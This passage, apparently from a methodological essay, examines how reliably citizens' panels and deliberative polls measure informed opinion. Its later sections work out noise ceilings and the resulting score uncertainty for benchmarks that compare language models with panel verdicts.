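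If each juror independently has a 60% chance of being right, a jury of 17 is right 80% of the time and a jury of 101 is right 98% of the time. Two juries of 17 would agree 68% of the time. If both options were equally likely to be correct beforehand, an answer that both juries chose would be right 94% of the time. If the juries split, at least one is wrong, and the two options are again equally likely to be correct.

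The warning also applies to different publics, unless the correct answer depends on where people live. On this view, the gap between Brazil and Germany may mean that one panel was mistaken or that a rule that suits one country does not suit the other. There may also be no correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the "main metaphysical assumption" of such theorems.

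Agreement is also no evidence that a verdict is correct if members are more often wrong than right. If each member were right only 40% of the time, two juries of 101 would still agree 96% of the time, almost always on the wrong answer.

The independence condition is the hardest to meet, because every member of a panel hears the same witnesses. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) argue that the truth usually affects jurors' votes only through the evidence they share. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors does not help. They prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1.

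Sharing the same evidence limits what parallel panels can show. Suppose a briefing and a set of witnesses support the correct answer 90% of the time, and panels are large enough that they always reach the verdict their evidence supports. Two panels with the same evidence will always agree, and they will be right 90% of the time, no more often than a single panel. If separate organisers gathered the evidence independently, the panels would agree only 82% of the time, but when they agreed, they would be right 99% of the time. Parallel panels are the best test of whether a verdict repeats, but panels run by different organisers are a better test of whether it is correct.

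Discussion weakens independence further. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in a working paper also called *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Discussion can inform people and so make them more likely to be right, but it also makes their errors more alike. Suppose each member of a large panel starts with a 60% chance of being right, and a fraction r of them then adopt the opinion of one persuasive member, who also has a 60% chance. When that person is wrong, the share of members who end up right is 0.6 × (1 − r), which falls below half once r exceeds one sixth. Beyond that point the majority is right only when the persuasive member is, which is 60% of the time. Two such panels, each with its own persuasive member, would agree 52% of the time, however large they were.

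### Agreeing on what matters

In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) expect less agreement from deliberation. They distinguish consensus on a question from "meta-consensus", agreement about what belongs in the argument.

| | Consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Which values should come first | Which disputed values are legitimate |
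| Beliefs | What a policy would do | Which disputed beliefs are credible |
| Preferences | What to do | What the choice is between |

The main example in *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) is a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through rainforest in northern Australia. In 2000, 12 jurors spent four days considering five options, from sealing the road to closing it. According to the paper's rankings, the number who put closure first rose from two to seven. The other five still wanted to keep the road open. But the jurors had come to see the decision as a choice between closing the road and all the other options, and they recognised both the environment and local people's access as legitimate concerns. They had also dropped the claim, prominent in the public debate, that erosion from the track was damaging coral reefs. When they rated this claim freely,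 all 12 agreed with it beforehand and all 12 disagreed afterwards.

Dryzek and Niemeyer describe agreement within one group, so applying their idea to two panels is an extension of it. If deliberation reveals which considerations matter on an issue, two panels from the same public should accept much the same values as legitimate and much the same beliefs as credible, even if their recommendations differ. Panels from different publics might share fewer beliefs, since a road, for example, does different damage in different places. They would probably still share many values, because psychological research that Dryzek and Niemeyer cite finds that people mostly accept the same basic values but rank them differently. The two Manchester juries on patient records fit this pattern, since their reasons were more alike than their votes.

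Meta-consensus does not guarantee good reasoning, because someone can accept that a consideration matters and then ignore it. Niemeyer and Dryzek therefore add a second test, "inter-subjective rationality". The more closely two people agree about values and beliefs, the more closely they should agree about what to do.

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures this. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, ask each participant to arrange 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", and then to rank a short list of policies. For every pair of participants, they calculate the correlation between the two people's arrangements of the statements (c) and the correlation between their policy rankings (s). The pair's distance from perfect consistency is:

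d = |c − s| / √2

Two people with c = 0.7 and s = 0.7 have a distance of zero, as do two people with c = −0.4 and s = −0.4, who disagree about the policies as much as about the reasons. A pair with c = 0.7 and s = −0.3, who share most of their reasons but want different policies, has a distance of 0.71. A group's DRI is higher when these distances are smaller. A random pattern scores about 0.

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums, nearly all citizen panels. The index rose in 16 and fell in three, and 11 of the rises were significant at the 5% level. The largest rise was on the Bloomfield Track jury, from −0.07 to 0.49. Activities that built up the group at the start, such as letting participants write their own rules for discussion, had the strongest effect.

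Comparison groups suggest that the survey alone did not cause the rise. In a study in Uppsala, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.53 in one deliberating group and from 0.43 to 0.67 in another, but fell from 0.40 to 0.28 among people who only answered the questions. All the forums were in Western countries, however, and the analysis includes only 387 of their 722 participants.

Pressure to conform could also raise the index if members copied one another's reasons as well as their preferences. Niemeyer and colleagues think this unlikely, because participants answered in private and many pairs who still disagreed also became more consistent.

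The DRI gave fairly consistent results in three energy forums, each held in a different Australian state and lasting three days. It rose from 0.25 to 0.48 in Western Australia, from 0.24 to 0.47 in New South Wales and from 0.28 to 0.62 in Victoria. The DRI can show that two panels reasoned equally well, but not whether they reached the same verdict. If every member of one panel had ranked the energy policies in the opposite order, the correlations between members, and so the DRI, would have been the same.

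### Reasonable people who end apart

The philosopher John Rawls thought that free societies will always contain people with different religious, moral and political doctrines. He called the causes of reasonable disagreement the "burdens of judgment". Evidence is often conflicting and hard to assess, and people who agree on which considerations matter may still weigh them differently. Many concepts are vague, and people's life experience affects how they interpret facts and values. A weekend of good discussion does not remove these burdens, so a pluralist who follows Rawls would not expect members of a panel to converge.

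This argument explains disagreement within a panel. People sometimes also use it to excuse disagreement between panels, but it doesn't explain that by itself when the panels come from the same public. If 55% of a public weighs the evidence one way and 45% the other, two large random panels should both finish near 55 to 45. The burdens of judgment can explain why two such panels finish far apart only if the same people could reasonably settle on different weights depending on how the conversation went. The Helensburgh jury's strong turn against wind farms might be a case of this, but a local difference or a skewed group would explain it equally well. This assumption isn't necessary for panels from different publics, because the people and their experiences differ from the start.

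Rawls expected people with different doctrines to agree on the basic principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. By that standard, a panel that voted to ban a minority religion would have failed even if every other panel voted the same way. Dryzek and Niemeyer doubt that this "overlapping consensus" can extend far beyond people who are already liberals.

### Lafont's objection to deference

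In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) objects to letting panels make binding decisions. She examines two reasons why citizens who did not take part might accept a panel's decision, and rejects both.

One reason to defer to a panel is that it is better informed. But if the quality of the decision is what counts, a group of experts might do better still, and it becomes hard to say why ordinary voters should decide anything. The other reason is that the members are "like us", so they reached the conclusion we would have reached. Lafont accepts, for the sake of argument, that a good sample resembles the public before it deliberates. Deliberation then changes its members' opinions, often considerably, while the public's opinions stay the same. The members also disagree with one another. Those in the minority heard the same evidence and discussed it for as long, yet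 came to the opposite conclusion, so outsiders cannot know which side they would have joined.

Lafont's objection applies even when panels agree, because it depends more on the margin of the vote than on whether the vote repeats. If ten panels in a row voted 55 to 45 in favour of a proposal, the verdict would be very reliable, but 45% of the public would still have been on the losing side had they taken part.

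Disagreement between panels also makes it hard to know which panel to trust. Lafont points out that nobody can trust both Oxfam and the Chamber of Commerce when they make opposite recommendations on poverty. Someone who wants to trust "people like me who have studied the issue" has the same problem if two panels from the same public contradict each other. The contradiction casts doubt even on the modest claim, which Lafont accepts, that a panel shows what most people would think.

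That also weakens her proposal. She wants minorities to be able to use a panel's verdict as independent evidence that an informed majority would support them. If 45% of the public would support a minority's position after deliberating, a majority of a 17-person jury would still back that position about a third of the time. A campaign could publicise that verdict in good faith, and its opponents could commission another jury and probably get the opposite result.

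Fishkin replies that a government has to follow some majority, and that the usual alternative is an ordinary poll of people who have hardly thought about the issue. In 2011, participants in a Japanese deliberative poll considered replacing state pensions with individual investment funds. Support fell from 69% to 29%, mainly because participants did not want to carry the investment risk themselves. Citizens who learn of that reason can judge it for themselves, so they need not defer blindly. Some defenders add that panel members are accountable in a different way from politicians, because they can explain their decision to the public and have to live with it.

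Fishkin's reply is convincing when the result is as clear as it was in Japan, where a second panel would have had to finish more than 20 points higher to reverse the majority. When only 52% of a panel supports a proposal, the choice is between an uninformed majority and an informed one that the next panel might overturn. Publishing the panel's arguments still helps citizens judge the proposal, but they have little reason to defer to such a close vote.

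### Shared reasons, opposite votes

In an invented example, a city recruits two panels of 100 and asks them whether to close its main shopping street to cars. Both panels hear the same evidence and agree that clean air, shops' trade and access for disabled people all matter. In both, members who put clean air first generally favour closure and members who put trade first generally oppose it. Panel A votes 60 to 40 for closure and panel B votes 60 to 40 against. With the design effect of 1.45 assumed earlier, a gap at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time if the public were evenly divided.

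| Position | Two panels from one city | Panels from two cities |
|---|---|---|
| Fishkin | Failure: they cannot both be accurate measures of the same public | No failure |
| Epistemic | Failure: one majority chose the wrong answer | Failure, unless the right answer differs between the cities |
| Dryzek and Niemeyer | No failure: they share reasons, and votes follow from priorities | No failure |
| Pluralist | No failure in anyone's reasoning | No failure |
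| Lafont | No failure by the panels, but a reason not to let either decide | No failure, but neither should decide for its city |

Some of these judgements would reverse for a different pair of panels. If both had voted 60 to 40 for closure, but panel A had dismissed disabled access as irrelevant, Fishkin would not object to the result. Dryzek and Niemeyer would object because panel A had left a legitimate concern out of its reasoning.

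Part of the dispute is about which questions have correct answers. If panels disagree about whether closing the street would reduce pollution, at least one is mistaken, because that is a factual question. But reasonable people can differ on whether cleaner air is worth some lost trade. An organiser who takes separate votes on the two questions can see whether the panels disagree about the facts, the trade-off or both.

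The pluralist and Fishkin can both be right about the 20-point gap. Every member of both panels may have reasoned well, and at least one panel may still be a poor guide to what the city as a whole would decide. A council can accept the gap if it only wants a fair hearing of the arguments, but it needs a larger panel, or several panels, to learn what its informed citizens think.

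## How reliable is a panel's verdict as a reference for scoring language models?

Anyone who scores a language model against a panel takes Fishkin's side in that dispute, at least provisionally. The score makes sense only if the panel's answer estimates something a model could get right or wrong, such as what an informed public would want. Any error in that estimate then becomes an error in the model's score.

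The evaluator can ask the model for its own view of each of the panel's proposals, ask it to predict what share of the public would agree, or give it hundreds of short biographies, called personas, and have it answer as each person in turn. The evaluator then compares the answers with the panel's, using either the tests for comparing two panels or the correlation across proposals. In another design, the evaluator ignores the model's opinions and checks whether people who discuss the proposals with it change their views in the same way as the panel did.

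Even a model that predicted the true level of support for every proposal would not get a perfect score. With the design effects assumed earlier, it would miss the result of a 400-person poll by 2.4 points on average, and that of a 17-person jury by about 13.

### Benchmarks that use deliberated verdicts

At least four studies from 2026 score models this way.

| Study | Human data | What it compares | How it treats error in the human data |
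|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | One South Korean poll (2017) | Share in favour of resuming construction, at three stages | Redraws the panel's answers as a random sample |
| Wali and Tayyab | One American poll (2019) | Shifts in opinion after a briefing | Intervals from that poll's participants and questions |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Four American polls (2019 to 2023) | Shifts in people who talk to a model | Acknowledges the noise but does not correct for it |
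| Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit* | 12 citizens' panels with 407 members | Gain in the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) | Resamples the 12 topics |

None of the four compares its human figures with those of a second panel on the same question or includes between-panel variance in its intervals. These omissions are more likely to undermine a result when the gap between model and panel is small.

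The Shin-Kori result mostly holds even if separate panels would have reached somewhat different verdicts. After the simulated debates, the six models finished 10 to 29 points below the real panel's 59.2% for resuming construction. Jang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.9 to 15.4 points for the closest model's gap. If separate Korean panels differed by a standard deviation of 4.4 points for reasons other than sampling, such as a persuasive expert, that interval would widen enough to include zero. For the furthest model, the standard deviation would have to be about 14 points, which seems unlikely.

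Wali and Tayyab also report large gaps. Hostility to the opposing party fell by 0.21 points among the human participants. It fell five to seven times as far in three models and barely changed in DeepSeek V3. Judging from the interval for the human figure, a second poll of the same size would probably have shown a fall of between 0.04 and 0.38 points. Even against a fall of 0.38, the three models would overshoot by a factor of about three or four, so the direction of their error is more certain than its size. The comparison is also uneven, because the human participants spent a weekend in discussion while the models only read a briefing.

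The human standard in Flechtner is less precise. In DelibSim, the benchmark in *Can LLMs deliberate?*, groups of five model agents discussed 12 topics that real citizens' panels had considered. With detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the agents' DRI rose by 0.029, about 30% of the human gain of 0.099. But the 95% interval for the human gain runs from 0.026 to 0.196, and at the lower end the agents would match the humans. The difference in starting diversity is more convincing, since the agents' initial answers were on average only a third as far apart as the human panellists'.

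Flechtner also describes a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025) that compared 54 models with 526 human participants in 24 cases. The humans had the higher average DRI in 19 cases. In some of the other five, the human score was unusually low, so a model may have appeared to do well only because the panel did badly.

### Deriving the noise ceiling

A noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could expect. Write panel A's support for proposal i as

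A_i = T_i + E_i

where T_i is the true level and E_i is the panel's error. A parallel panel B has the same true levels and its own independent errors of the same size. The correlation between the two panels across proposals is then the share of the variance that comes from real differences between proposals:

r = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(E)]

A perfect model answers T_i every time. Its correlation with panel A is

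Var(T) / √(Var(T) × [Var(T) + Var(E)]) = √r

The ceiling on a model's correlation with a panel is higher than the correlation between two panels, because both panels contain error and a perfect prediction would not. A model can therefore match a panel more closely than a second panel does. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) gives an example from a survey whose respondents were split randomly into halves. Across 21 questions, the differences between ideological groups in one half correlated at 0.35 with those in the other, while one model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47. The ceiling was √0.35, or 0.59.

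Averaging k parallel panels divides the error variance by k, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

r_k = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

| Correlation between two panels | Ceiling against one panel | Against the average of two | Against the average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Constant errors don't affect a correlation, so a model that overestimates support by 20 points on every proposal can still reach the highest achievable correlation. Evaluators should also report the average gap between the model's predictions and the panel's support.

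Estimating r requires parallel panels, and few exist. The two Manchester juries on patient records allow a rough estimate. Across the seven possible users of the records, the juries' final levels of support correlated at 0.94, so the ceiling for a model scored on levels would be 0.97. The shifts in support correlated at only 0.09, for a ceiling of about 0.31. Seven questions and 34 people are too few to estimate either number precisely, but the contrast is plausible. Both juries trusted NHS staff far more than insurers, which makes levels easy to reproduce, while the shifts were smaller and include the error of both the initial and final votes.

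A larger panel gives a better, though still approximate, estimate of r and the ceiling for shifts. In the American part of the 2023 Meta forum, average ratings moved by 0.27 points among deliberators and 0.16 among controls. If the controls' movement was all noise, the noise in the deliberators' shifts would be about 0.15, after allowing for their larger number and the design effect of 1.45. Noise would then make up (0.15/0.27)², or 31%, of the variance in their shifts. That puts r at about 0.69 and the ceiling at 0.83, assuming that shifts in both groups are roughly normal and centred on zero.

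For levels of support, suppose the true values vary across proposals with a standard deviation of 15 points. With a standard error of three points, r would be 0.96 and the ceiling 0.98. Both figures for the American panel are optimistic because they leave out anything that affected the whole panel.

Splitting one panel into random halves also makes r too high, because both halves hear the same experts. Assigning individuals rather than whole groups to the halves raises r further, because members of the same group then end up in both halves.

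### How the ceiling changes the published results

In the study by Wali and Tayyab, GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from the human participants on 12 of the 47 policy questions (26%). A second human panel might have done so just as often. If two human panels' shifts correlate at 0.69 and are normally distributed around zero, the panels will move in opposite directions on arccos(0.69)/π of the questions, which is also 26%. However, the 0.69 comes from a different poll, and the 2019 shifts may have been more reliable. The model's reversal on four of the five questions about the opposing party is also harder to explain this way.

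Noise has the opposite effect on Hewitt and colleagues, whose finding is a positive association. Their estimates contain error from the polls and from their own experiment, and the two combine:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_poll × r_experiment)

If the true correlation were 0.6, with reliabilities of 0.69 for the poll and 0.6 for the experiment, the observed correlation would be only 0.39. The association was still significant for the questions on chatbots (p = 0.01) and American policy (p = 0.02). There was no evidence of an association among controls, who talked to a model about travel. So the overall finding is probably stronger than it looks.

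After correcting for multiple tests, Hewitt and colleagues found no overall differences between the models on any topic, but their experiment could only have detected large ones. With six models, 12 topics and a 75% chance of discussing the assigned topic, about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. Participants' views on the chatbot proposals changed by 1.30 points on average, so the standard error of a model's average shift is about 0.25, assuming roughly normal changes. That is nearly as large as the American panel's average shift.

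### Thirty out of 36

A small gap between models' scores can mean little. On the majority verdicts from the 2023 forum, a model that matched Spain's exactly would score 36 out of 36 against Spain and 30 out of 36 (83%) against Brazil. Another model that scored 31 (86%) against Brazil would lead by three percentage points on a leaderboard, a difference of one proposal.

That proposal could be to let any chatbot give responses that some people find offensive, as long as users are informed. Support was 50.8% in Spain and 49.7% in Brazil, so the Spanish panel's answer counts as an error when the Brazilian panel is the reference. If the two models differed only on this proposal, a second Brazilian panel would reverse their ranking about 47% of the time.

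This example is typical. Brazilian support was within about two points of 50% on four of the six proposals where the two countries' majorities differed. A second Brazilian panel would probably agree with the Spanish majority on one or two of those four.

A lead of three proposals, or eight percentage points, can be weak evidence that one model is better. Suppose two models disagree on seven proposals, and the panel agrees with one on five of them and with the other on two. If neither model were better, a split at least that uneven would occur 45% of the time, and more often if the proposals were related.

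A perfect model, one that always identifies the true majority, would not score 36 either. By the earlier estimate, two panels from one country should disagree on about two of the 36 proposals. A perfect model would disagree with a panel somewhat less often, on one or two proposals on average, because only the panel can be wrong about the true majority. A model that regularly matches every verdict of a single panel is suspect, because it must be matching the panel's errors too.

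A language model could match a panel's verdict by memorising published results. When Jang and colleagues asked the six models directly, all of them knew that the Korean panel had recommended resuming construction of the plant. Knowing this did not help them here, since disguising the plant's name brought no model more than two points closer to the panel and moved three models further away. Another benchmark might be easier to memorise.

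The agreement between countries should not be used as the ceiling for a model's score. Brazil and Spain agreed on 30 out of 36 items, but some of their disagreement is real, as on drawing perspectives from the country where a chatbot was made. A model that predicts these differences correctly could reasonably score 33 for Brazil.

The real figure for two Brazilian panels is probably between 30 and the optimistic estimate of 34, and measuring it would require a second Brazilian panel.

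### How noisy are the alternatives?

Evaluators who reject panels as too noisy would have to use other human answers, such as annotators' labels or ordinary surveys, which also contain error. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that draw, takes its reliability target from an earlier set of creativity ratings by human judges. In those ratings, a single judge had a reliability of 0.39, and averaging eight judges' scores raised it to 0.84. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected human judgements about meaning, estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item for judgements made out of context and 25 to 29 for judgements made in context. The in-context estimate implies, by the Spearman–Brown formula, that a single rater has a reliability of only about 0.25.

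Agreement can be poor even among trained raters using the same rubric. Two researchers from the Korean study scored 105 turns from the simulated debates. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.64 for respect towards others but 0.19 for how well speakers justified their claims.

Annotators also have habits that affect everything they label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters a reproducible comparison of models needs. When the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of text-to-speech systems in Indian languages, rankings typically stabilised with 100 to 200 raters. Even then, small differences between neighbouring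 systems needed cautious interpretation.

Ordinary surveys with large samples measure average opinion precisely, but they measure differences between groups much less precisely. In the split-half example, the correlation of 0.35 between halves implies a reliability of 0.52 for the full sample's ideological differences. Surveying the same people twice also tests reliability. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) recommends also reporting test-retest figures for simulated publics, and notes that the human figures are lower bounds because some people really change their minds between surveys.

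The table puts these standards together. The two panel rows use the rough estimates for the American panel.

| Human standard | Reliability | Ceiling for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| One judge rating creativity (*PainterBench*) | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Eight judges rating creativity (*PainterBench*) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Ideological differences in a full survey sample (*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*) | 0.52 | 0.72 |
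| Levels of support in a panel of about 400 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Shifts in support in a panel of about 400 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

A large panel's final levels are thus at least as repeatable as the average of eight annotators, but its shifts are less repeatable. The comparison slightly favours the panel, because the annotators' figures come from real repeated ratings, while the panel's figures leave out errors shared by all its members. The comparison also doesn't test whether either standard measures the right thing. If an evaluator wants to know what people would think after deliberating, a survey of people who have not deliberated doesn't measure that, however reliable it is.

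### Better references and what they cost

Running parallel panels is the most useful remedy and the most expensive. A second panel of the same size roughly doubles the cost, but organisers can get part of the benefit by dividing the people they already have. Suppose sampling 400 people gives a standard error of three points, and factors specific to each panel, such as its experts, add a standard deviation of four points to its verdict. One panel of 400 then has a total standard error of √(3² + 4²), or 5.0 points. The average of two separate panels of 200 has a standard error of √(3² + 4²/2), or 4.1 points. The organisers pay for a second set of expert sessions but recruit no extra participants. They would have to keep the panels separate, and use different experts if they want to measure the experts' influence. Keeping one panel's results unpublished would also provide a test that no model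 can have memorised.

With an estimate of between-panel variance, evaluators can report intervals that account for disagreement between panels. The estimate should draw on many proposals and, ideally, on several pairs of panels. The variance of the gap between a model and a panel is then the sum of the model's sampling variance, the panel's sampling variance and the between-panel variance that sampling does not explain. Including the last term widens the intervals, which will leave many models tied.

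Scoring against the whole distribution avoids treating 49.7% and 50.3% as opposite results. It also catches models that match the average answer but not the variety of answers. In the Korean study, two personas from the same demographic group chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents. Adding random noise to the answers does not fix this, according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, because the simulated publics lack stable differences between people in the same party.

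Two random samples from one public will differ by chance, so the distance between a model's distribution of answers and a panel's needs a baseline. For the Korean panel's split between resuming, halting and undecided, Jang and colleagues put the distance between two samples of the same distribution at 0.03, and the models' distance from the panel at 0.13 to 0.29. Most of the work falls to organisers, who must release full distributions or individual answers. The Korean committee released individual answers only for the first survey, so the researchers could not follow individual participants through the later ones.

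Dropping near-ties takes little work, but it makes a benchmark easier. Five of the eight proposals that divided the countries in 2023 had Brazilian support within six points of 50%. Removing those five would raise the Spain-copying model's score against Brazil from 30 out of 36 (83%) to 29 out of 31 (94%). The closest questions are often the ones on which a government most wants advice, so a benchmark that leaves them out is a poor test of how a model handles controversy.

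Evaluators can keep close votes in the reference but give them less weight. Each proposal can carry a weight of 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the panel shows the true majority. The Brazilian vote of 49.7% would get a weight of about 0.07, while the 65% vote for using data on online activity would count almost fully. Whichever rule evaluators choose, they should fix it before they see any model's score, because a different cut-off can change which model wins.

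Models that serve several countries need a separate reference for each. Support for using online activity to personalise chats averaged 49.8% over the four countries, but it was 65% in Brazil and 32% in Germany. A model that predicted the average would look accurate against the pooled figure but be about 15 points too low for Brazil and 18 points too high for Germany. Separate references multiply the cost of recruitment, translation and parallel panels. Hewitt and colleagues limit their conclusions to the United States because they used only American polls and participants.

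Finally, evaluators should score shifts as well as levels. A model can score well on levels by knowing which ideas are popular, without having learned how deliberation changes opinions. Scoring shifts tests that knowledge directly, but the ceiling is lower, and isolating the effect of deliberation requires a control group, which adds noise. With the American figures, subtracting the controls' shifts would lower the reliability from 0.69 to about 0.51 and the ceiling from 0.83 to 0.72. A correlation of 0.6 with the panel would then be respectable for shifts but poor for levels, so evaluators should report each score with its own ceiling.
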